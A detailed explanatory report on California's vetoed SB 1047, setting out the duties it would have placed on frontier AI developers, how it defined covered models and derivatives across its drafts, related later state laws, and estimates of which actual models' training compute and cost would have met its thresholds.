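# Duties California's SB 1047 would have imposed on developers of frontier AI models

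## What SB 1047 was and when its duties would have applied

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote it. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, test it before use, hire outside auditors and report dangerous incidents to the state Attorney General. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it covered models based on their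 size and cost, without regard to whether they were used in high-risk settings.

In this report, "the bill" without a date means the enrolled text, the version sent to the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Its duties concerned covered models, those above both a computing threshold and a cost threshold, and covered model derivatives, which are copies of those models, modified or not. The duties were meant to prevent critical harm, the bill's term for a short list of very grave outcomes such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

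### Weights, operations and prices

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's input. SB 1047 defined each of these numbers, called a model weight, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, the model, so the bill treated the theft or escape of weights as a possible safety incident.

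During training, the developer sets the model's weights by running data through the model, comparing its output with the desired output, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. These steps are all arithmetic, and the bill measured the size of a training run by the total number of calculations, which it called "integer or floating-point operations" (floating-point numbers are roughly the computer's version of decimals). Multiplying two numbers is one operation. The main threshold for a covered model was 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

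This total of 10^26 operations is easy to confuse with hardware speed in operations per second. The bill used both measures, defining a computing cluster partly by a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. A real run on the same machines would take longer because clusters do not sustain their theoretical top speed.

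Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, which changes the model's weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals, so the bill's broader term, post-training modification, covered the removal of safeguards as well as fine-tuning, added tools and integration with other software. A person who fine-tuned a covered model on a large enough scale would have become the developer of a new covered model, with duties of their own.

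How much a developer can do about a model after release depends on the kind of release. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests to the model. The developer can add safeguards, cut off a user or switch the model off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run, copy and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot take them back. The bill did not use the term "open-weight", but its phrase for release, making a model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", is broad enough to cover both kinds. Some duties, including the shutdown duty, applied only to copies the developer controlled, not those others had downloaded. The duty to put safeguards in place before release was not limited in this way.

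The cost threshold was $100 million for an original training run, based on the market price of renting computing power from a cloud provider. That price applied even if the developer owned its chips and paid no rent. The developer would multiply the amount of computing power in the run by the average market price at the start of training, as it reasonably assessed that price. Salaries, data and earlier failed experiments did not count. If the market price halved, a run that previously would have counted as $150 million would count as $75 million and fall below the threshold.

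### The duties in order

SB 1047 would have put almost all of a developer's duties in a single new section of California's Business and Professions Code, 22603, covering a model from the start of training onward. The table lists the duties in the order a developer would have faced them.

| When | Duty | Provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training begins | Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | 22603(a)(1) |
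| | Build the capability for a prompt full shutdown | (a)(2) |
| | Write a safety and security protocol, the binding plan for managing the risk of critical harm | (a)(3) |
| | Put senior staff in charge of following the protocol as written | (a)(4) |
| | Keep an unredacted copy while the model is available and for five years after | (a)(5) |
| | Publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General | (a)(7) |
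| | Take reasonable care to add any other appropriate measures | (a)(8) |
| Before any use beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm | (b)(1) |
| | Record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure | (b)(2) |
| | Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place | (b)(3) |
| | Take reasonable care that others can trace the model's actions back to it | (b)(4) |
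| | Hold the model back if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | (c) |
| Within 30 days of first such use | Send the Attorney General a first statement of compliance | (h) |
| Every year | Review the protocol | (a)(6) |
| | Re-evaluate all procedures, protections and safeguards | (d) |
| | Hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted report | (e) |
| | Send the Attorney General a new statement with a senior officer's signature | (f) |
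| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the Attorney General | (g) |
| At all times | Leave employees free to report violations and dangers, and give them an anonymous internal channel | 22607 |

The second stage could have begun before a model's release. It would have started with any use "not exclusively related to" training the model, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that kept a new model entirely in-house but used it to write the company's software would have had to complete the full assessment before that use began. The deadline for its first compliance statement would have run from the same point.

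The first stage lists what a developer must do "before beginning to initially train" a model, and it includes reviewing the protocol every year and publishing an updated protocol within 30 days of a material change. A developer could not carry out a yearly review before training begins, so the sensible reading is that both are continuing duties placed under the wrong heading. The table moves the yearly review accordingly.

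A developer that had already filed a statement for a covered model would not have had to file another within 30 days of first using a copy or modified version of it. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would have run from when the developer learned of the incident or learned enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred.

Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in meeting all of these obligations. Section 22604 would have placed separate duties on companies that operate large computing clusters, whether or not they develop models.

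### The calendar

GovBuddy's *SB 53*, an account of a later law, explains that most California bills take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, unless they have an urgency clause or their own operative date. SB 1047 had no urgency clause and no operative date for the act as a whole, so if the governor had signed it in September 2024, it should have taken effect on January 1, 2025.

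Most of the developer's duties would have applied from January 1, 2025. The yearly audits would have started a year later, on January 1, 2026, as would civil penalties for violations that cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or that pose an imminent threat to public safety. During 2025 the Attorney General could already have sued for an injunction or damages. The Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member state body, and yearly inflation adjustments to the bill's dollar figures would also have started on January 1, 2026.

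By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the computing thresholds and setting binding requirements for audits, along with guidance on preventing critical harm. The Board would have had to approve all of these before they took effect. If the agency missed the deadline for the thresholds, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it acted. The bill had no such fallback for the audit rules, so developers could have gone through a first year of audits with only "best practices for auditors" to define an audit.

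If a developer had started training a covered model in March 2025, used it for the company's own programming in September, and released it to the public in November, the developer would have needed the protocol, the security measures and the shutdown capability in place by March. It would have had to finish the risk assessment by September and file its first compliance statement in October, a month before the public release. The first audit would have come in 2026.

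The bill had no transitional clause, so it is less clear how it would have applied to a model already in training on January 1, 2025. The first-stage duties applied before training started, and that point would already have passed. On a plain reading, the model would still have been subject to the ban on unreasonably risky use, the yearly duties and the 72-hour reporting requirement, because these did not depend on when training began.

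### The twelve published versions

The wording of the duties changed repeatedly before the bill reached the governor. BillSponsor and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* list the same twelve versions with the same dates. The stages in the table come from BillSponsor's record of actions.

| Date (2024) | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| February 7 | Introduced in the Senate |
| March 20 | Author's amendments, ahead of the Senate Judiciary Committee's vote |
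| April 8 | Amendments from the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| April 16 | Author's amendments, ahead of the Senate Governmental Organization Committee's vote |
| April 30 | Author's amendments, ahead of the Senate Appropriations Committee's hearing |
| May 16 | Amendments from the Senate Appropriations Committee; the Senate passed this version on May 21 |
| June 5 | Author's amendments in the Assembly |
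| June 20 | Amendments from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee |
| July 3 | Amendments from the Assembly Judiciary Committee |
| August 19 | Amendments from the Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| August 22 | Amendments on the Assembly floor |
| September 3 | Enrolled text |

March, May and July each have a single version of the bill, so "the July draft" means the text of July 3. April, June and August each have more than one, and a reference to a draft from those months needs the day. BillSponsor's record shows no amendment after August 22, so the enrolled text should match that day's version. Commentary from before the August amendments is partly out of date. For example, the earlier drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to receive developers' certifications and oversee them, but the enrolled text does not.

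### The later state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on much of the same subject matter. The effective dates are January 1, 2026 for California's law and January 1, 2027 for the other two (DLA Piper, 2026).

Wiener also wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a similar published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly independent audit to the same basic scheme. Both the audit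 and framework requirements start on January 1, 2028.

The three laws are closely related. New York amended its act to align with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Illinois modeled much of its law on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. It noted that developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what they disclose.

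## How the bill defined covered models, derivatives and developers

Nearly all of SB 1047's duties fell on the developer of a covered model. The definition of a covered model derivative determined how far the developer remained responsible for versions that other people copied or changed. All three definitions depended on the amount and cost of computing, regardless of the model's purpose. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted this with Colorado's AI law, which regulates models by business sector or application.

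### Two routes to a covered model

Until January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's enrolled text gave two ways for a model to become a covered model.

| Route | Computing | Cost of that computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million |
| Fine-tuning an existing covered model | At least 3×10^25 operations | More than $10 million |

Under each route, a model had to meet both a computing threshold and a cost threshold. The bill would not have covered a model trained with 2×10^26 operations for $80 million, or one trained with 9×10^25 operations for $150 million. Falling prices could therefore exempt models but not bring any under the bill. The cost threshold could exclude a model that met the computing threshold only if computing cost less than $1 per 10^18 operations for initial training, or about 33 cents for fine-tuning.

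The developer's assessment of the cost had to be reasonable. No state body had to approve it, but the Attorney General could have disputed an unreasonably low figure. The calculation used market prices at the start of the run, so a later rise in rental prices could not push a model over the dollar threshold, but using more computing than planned could. A company that planned 9×10^25 operations and then extended the run past 10^26 might have acquired duties that it should have met before the run began.

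The bill would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation using California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. A state agency could have updated the operation counts from 2027, but not the dollar figures. The later SB 53 also classifies developers by size, with $500 million in revenue separating large developers from the rest, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

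The bill used "fine-tuning" more narrowly than engineers do, counting only further training of a covered model or a derivative of one. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8×10^25 operations and another trains it further with 5×10^25 more. The resulting model would not be covered through fine-tuning, because the starting model was not covered. The two runs total 1.3×10^26 operations, but the bill did not say whether different companies' runs add up when determining whether a model is covered through initial training. The bill is probably better read as not combining them, since it defined a developer as the person that performs the initial training.

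### The four kinds of derivative

A covered model derivative was any of the following:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, such as added tools or removed safeguards;
3. a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
4. a copy combined with other software.

The last item on the list adds little, because the bill's definition of post-training modification already included combining a model with other software. The cost condition on fine-tuned copies is a more serious problem and was probably included by mistake.

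Making a derivative created no duties for the person who made it. Instead, the bill used the term to extend the original developer's duties. The duties to protect against theft and to provide for shutdown extended only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The duties to take reasonable care before release, which concerned safeguards and tracing, also covered derivatives that other people would control.

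### Who counted as the developer

A developer was a person that "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or through a fine-tuning run above both fine-tuning limits. Owning, hosting, selling or using a model did not make a person its developer. "Person" included individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would not have been a developer.

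Because the definition of a developer focused on training, if a company trained a covered model and then sold the weights outright, keeping no copy, the buyer would not have been a developer. The seller would still have been one but would no longer have controlled the model. As worded, the bill would then not have required anyone to keep the ability to shut the model down.

A company might also have tried to split a large fine-tuning run among several firms, each below the limits. Nathan Calvin addressed this in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Open models may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before release, and Calvin explained that a person would have obligations only after doing the entire threshold amount alone. Calvin relied on the common law to stop firms from coordinating their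 runs to evade the rule. The bill covered such coordination more directly by including a "group of persons acting in concert" in its definition of "person".

### Three cases

Under SB 1047, a company that downloaded an open-weight covered model and spent $2 million fine-tuning it on legal documents would not have been a developer and would have had no duties. The original developer would have remained responsible for the copy, at least as the bill's supporters read it, but mostly through duties that applied before release. The bill required the developer's testing procedure to assess the risks of post-training modifications, and it barred the developer from publishing the weights if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. It did not require the developer to be able to shut down the fine-tuned copy or to report incidents involving it, because the developer would not have controlled that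 copy.

If the company spends $15 million instead, the answer depends on how much computing the money buys. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited rough estimates from early 2024 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented older A100 chips. At those prices, $15 million buys between 1.4×10^25 and 2.1×10^25 operations. The company passes the cost test but fails the computing test, so its model is a derivative and the original developer stays responsible.

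$15 million would buy the full 3×10^25 operations only if the price of computing fell to 50 cents per 10^18 operations. The company would then become the developer of a new covered model. It would need its own protocol, security measures and shutdown capability before fine-tuning began, and later its own risk assessment, audits and compliance statements. The original developer would still have some responsibility, because its protocol would have to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

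The third company builds a travel-booking app on a covered model that it uses through the developer's hosted service. It has trained nothing and has no duties. The app combines the model with other software, so the combination is a derivative, and the developer must consider such uses when it tests the model and designs safeguards. Because the model still runs on the developer's servers, the developer must also protect it, be able to shut it down and report incidents affecting it. These last three duties depend on the developer's control of the model. If the app company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, the developer no longer has those duties for that copy, and the app company does not take them over.

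### How the drafts changed the tests

The definitions went through five main forms.

| Text (2024) | Covered model | When further training makes a new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 7 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance | No set point |
| May 16 | More than 10^26 operations, or enough computing to match what that achieved in 2024 | No set point |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 25 percent of the original model's training operations |
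| June 20 | As on June 5, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations | At least 3×10^25 operations |
| August 19 | As on June 20, but the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | At least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

The February bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined covered models by capability as well as computing power. It covered models that could reasonably be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. It also covered models that scored below the threshold on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

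The words "in 2024" could be read as limiting the computing test to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) explained in April that the phrase had been left in by mistake during earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. By May the phrase appeared only in the performance test, where it fixed the standard at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024.

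That performance test would have covered smaller and smaller training runs over time, because developers need fewer operations to match a 2024 model as training methods improve. The California Legislature's June 5 text removed the test and added the $100 million condition. Mowshowitz objected that the law would now weaken over time instead of strengthening, since $100 million buys more computing each year. But Mowshowitz expected the practical loss to be small, because the largest models would soon cost far more than that.

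The June 5 text also responded to a complaint about derivatives. Earlier drafts counted every modified copy as a derivative, however much work a later company put in, unless someone had trained the model "entirely independently". *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the bill for not drawing a reasonable line between a derivative and a new model. The issue mattered most for open-weight releases. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* gave the example of Meta, which trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making. Meta probably cannot stop someone from downloading a model and fine-tuning those refusals away.

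Under the June 5 version of the bill, a copy stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. Developers who released models in a form that others could fine-tune had to give those users enough information to calculate this limit. The limit was 2.5×10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26 operations, and 2.5×10^26 for one trained with 10^27, which was well above the computing threshold for a covered model trained from scratch. Two weeks later, a fixed limit of 3×10^25 operations replaced the ratio, so the limit could no longer exceed that threshold and the disclosure was no longer needed.

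### The Assembly privacy committee's changes and its doubt

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the amendments that introduced the fixed figure. The committee also closed a loophole for unmodified copies. The June 5 text exempted derivatives from most of its requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, but did not specify that the copy had to be of someone else's model. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to different hardware and claimed the copy was exempt. The amendments made the developer responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

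The committee rewrote the definition of developer for a similar reason. Until then, a developer was anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with exceptions for computing clusters, application developers and end users, among others. The committee asked whether OpenAI could escape the definition by buying a computing cluster and using it only to train its next model. The new definition dropped the exceptions and depended only on who had trained the model.

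The committee was less confident about its proposed fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations. The original developer would remain responsible for its model through further training equal to nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over that range. It cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). But according to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens.

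That is a ratio of 65 million to one. If each token takes the same number of operations in fine-tuning as in training, fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations on 200,000 tokens would take about 1.5×10^18 operations, which would cost one to two dollars at Clark's prices. The threshold was about 20 million times as many operations. The comparison is loose, because the committee warned that the leaked figure might be unreliable and because changing a model's behavior is much less than making it able to cause mass casualties. But the gap is so large that better figures would be unlikely to close it.

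A threshold at this level could decide when responsibility passes from one company to another, but not mark the point where fine-tuning makes a safe model dangerous. Mowshowitz defended leaving responsibility with the original developer, who had done most of the work, until someone else had done a substantial share. The objection is that the original developer cannot see or veto what strangers do with published weights. However, it can fine-tune its own model to remove the safeguards before release and test what the result can do, which is roughly what the enrolled text's testing provisions called for. The committee's remedy was to let a regulator update the thresholds from 2027 as evidence came in.

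### The $10 million floor and the gap it left

According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the fine-tuning route still had no minimum cost in July. Amendments that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved by 11 votes to 3 on August 15 (FastDemocracy) added a minimum of $10 million. Calvin presented this as permanent protection for the open-source community that no agency could change, since anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no obligations. At Clark's prices, 3×10^25 operations cost between $21 million and $33 million, so the minimum would have made no difference until prices fell far enough.

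The bill repeated this condition in its definition of a derivative, where it has the wrong effect. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the cost of fine-tuning "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, the two definitions classify fine-tuned copies as follows:

| Fine-tuning operations | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3×10^25 | Neither | Derivative |
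| Above 3×10^25 | Neither | New covered model |

The $2 million fine-tune from the first case falls in the top left cell because it used too little compute to make the company a developer and cost too little to count as the original developer's derivative. The same would be true of almost all fine-tuning. At Clark's prices, only fine-tuning runs between roughly 10^25 and 3×10^25 operations would have produced derivatives. If compute cost less than 33 cents per 10^18 operations, no fine-tuning run would have produced one.

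Replacing "exceeds" with "does not exceed" would not fully repair the definition, because copies in the top right and bottom left cells would then be neither derivatives nor covered models. The definition needed an "or", so that a copy was a derivative if its fine-tuning fell below either limit. A smaller mismatch is that the yearly inflation adjustment applied to the $10 million in the definition of a covered model but not to the $10 million in the definition of a derivative.

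Several contemporary accounts of the August text described the definition without mentioning the gap. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* called a derivative a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no cost condition. Pillsbury (2024), another law firm, also listed fine-tuned models without one. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stated that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million stay the original developer's responsibility. Inside Global Tech, a blog from the law firm Covington, included the cost condition but said derivatives needed at least 3×10^25 operations, which is the test for a new covered model. The bill set that number as a maximum for derivatives.

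If the question had reached a court, a developer could have simply pointed to the word "exceeds", which is clear and appears twice in the definition of a derivative, once for the period before 2027 and once for the period after. The Legislature was also trying to reassure open-weight developers in August, and freeing them from responsibility for strangers' small modifications would have fit that aim.

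The argument against the literal reading is stronger. California courts start with the ordinary meaning of the words, but they can depart from it when the literal result is absurd or defeats the law's evident purpose. Here the literal result is close to backward, because the original developer would be responsible for someone else's $12 million fine-tune but not for a $2 million one. Under the June text, every copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations counted as a derivative, and Calvin's account of the August changes mentions only relief for the people doing the fine-tuning. An advocate's explanation carries less weight in court than a committee's analysis, but the cost wording is also nearly identical in the two definitions, which suggests that someone copied it. Section 7 would also have required courts to construe the bill liberally to achieve its purposes.

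A court might also have avoided the issue by relying on another kind of derivative, a copy combined with other software, which counted regardless of cost. Almost everyone who runs a fine-tuned model combines it with other software. But this reading would have made the limits on fine-tuned copies pointless. A court would probably have treated cheap fine-tunes as derivatives, though with more hesitation if the Attorney General was seeking a penalty from a company that had followed the bill's literal wording.

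The outcome would have mattered less for open-weight releases than for a developer's own products. The developer of an open-weight model would still have had to test for the effects of post-training modifications, and it could not have released a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling critical harm, including through someone else's modified copy. But if a developer had spent $3 million turning its covered model into a customer-service version, the bill's literal wording would have excluded that version from both the shutdown requirement and the 72-hour reporting rule, even though it ran on the developer's own servers.

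## Which actual models would have been covered

No known model met the bill's definition in June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the bill's threshold. It thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, but did not rule it out. The committee also acknowledged that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless.

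### Estimates for named models

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. This is easy when the developer discloses the model's size and the amount of training data, because training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 operations. For other models, outsiders estimate compute from the hardware, the length of the training run or the model's performance. To find large models, for example, the research organization Epoch AI searched benchmark leaderboards for scores that matched those of models known to have used more than 10^25 operations.

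| Model | Release | Training operations | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2×10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | More than 10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Undisclosed | Unclear |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5×10^26 | Yes |
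| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 (Anthropic) | Late 2025 and 2026 | Probably less than 10^26 | Probably not |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Anthropic) | 2026 | Perhaps 3×10^26 | Probably |

The figures for GPT-4 and the two Grok models come from Epoch AI, and those for Llama and DeepSeek follow from the six-operations rule. DeepSeek-V3's total is low for the model's size because it uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. The Claude figures are much less certain. They come from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

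Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. The timing fits Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer starting from Llama 3.1's total in July 2024 would reach 10^26 around February 2025.

Growth did not continue so smoothly at every company. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4.5 disappointed many observers and seemed to support reports that larger pretraining runs (the first and usually longest stage of training, on general text) were no longer worthwhile. Forecasts based on the trend still implied many covered models. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

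### What 10^26 operations cost

The bill's second test priced a run at market rates for cloud computing. The price can be worked out as follows:

Cost = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price per chip

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. At 40 percent utilization, a chip with a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, completes 1.44×10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $100 million at $1.44 per chip-hour.

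When DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost in December 2024, it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million and meets the bill's cost threshold. At $1.25 it costs $87 million, and the bill would not have covered the model despite its compute. Lower utilization raises the cost, so an inefficient developer could have had duties that an efficient one avoided. At 30 percent utilization, the rental price at which the run reaches the threshold falls to $1.08.

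Newer chips and less precise number formats both raise the break-even price, because they let a chip do more work per hour. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, but they can use 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and chips such as the H100 process those about twice as fast. The table compares the H100 with Nvidia's newer B200, assuming 40 percent utilization throughout.

| Chip and number format | Operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Hourly price at which the run costs $100 million |
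| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit | 10^15 | 69 million | $1.44 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2×10^15 | 35 million | $2.88 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25×10^15 | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5×10^15 | 15 million | $6.48 |

If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $123 million with 16-bit numbers and $62 million with 8-bit numbers. The bill counted integer and floating-point operations equally at any precision, so both runs have the same operation count, but only the 16-bit run exceeds the cost threshold. The gap is wider on Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after the B200, where Nesov estimates that 8-bit operations run 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones.

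The cost test would have mattered only for training runs not far above 10^26 operations. At $4 per GPU-hour on B200s with 8-bit numbers, $100 million buys about 1.6×10^26 operations, so any larger run would meet both the compute and cost tests. Grok 4's estimated 5×10^26 operations would cost about $309 million at that rate. On H100s with 16-bit numbers, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost $100 million only if the rental price fell to 29 cents per GPU-hour.

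The bill did not define "average market price" further. Cloud companies charge less for a chip reserved for a year than for one rented by the hour, and the bill did not specify which price applied. A developer whose training cost was near the threshold could reasonably have argued for the lower price. Published estimates of training costs do not settle whether a model would have been covered either, because they often measure something else. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it spreads the cost of the computing cluster over the training period instead of pricing the run at rental rates.

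### Anthropic's 2026 statement

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a rare first-hand account of leading models' training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that outside estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities.

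The statement did not give a figure for each model. Nesov thought it allowed for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to be above 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed 3×10^26 for the Opus 4 series and now considered a total about four times lower, 7.5×10^25. If Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 were too high by the same factor, the true total would be 1.25×10^26, still over the compute threshold but close enough that coverage would depend on the cost test.

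Under SB 1047, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have carried no duties of its own. If that model advanced the frontier in 2026, it was by definition stronger than Grok 4, so the bill would have covered Grok 4 but not the stronger model. The thresholds were meant to spare small companies, but Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A single run of 10^26 operations at $2 per H100-hour would cost about 1.4 percent of that.

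As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that rate held for two years, a developer in late 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2024 using about 2.8×10^24 operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used. On H100s at $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $4 million.

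The performance test in earlier drafts, which compared models with one trained using 10^26 operations in 2024, would almost certainly have covered the frontier Claude models of 2026. But it would have been awkward to apply, because Epoch AI estimates that nobody released a model trained with that much compute in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one.

From 2027, a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but this would not have solved the problem because the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a run of that size would still have cost only $14 million at $2 per H100-hour. The committee warned in 2024 that if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the Legislature might have to change the dollar figure.

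There is still a case for a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends one as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer evaluation, if regulators update the number and add other measures. Nesov also pointed out that a threshold's usefulness depends largely on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations and newer methods cut that by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. The threshold would then exclude only models weaker than Fable 5.0, at least until methods improved again.

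A threshold could also be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit based on it would not weaken in the same way. But it does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill in coding and science.

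### Compute the bill did not clearly count

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The bill counted the computing power with which a model was "trained" but did not define training. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then uses 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model exceeds the compute threshold only if both stages count.

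The reinforcement learning would count as more training by the same developer, even if the company called it fine-tuning, which had its own threshold. Under the bill, fine-tuning had to start from a covered model or derivative, and a model trained with 8×10^25 operations is not yet covered. The bill's definition of a model weight as a parameter "adjusted through training" supports the same reading.

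How much of the second stage counts is less clear. If 3×10^25 of its operations go into producing attempts and 10^25 into adjusting weights, leaving out the attempts lowers the total to 9×10^25. The attempts should probably count, since the developer cannot adjust the weights until the model has produced something to grade. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the question makes no difference for the Claude models.

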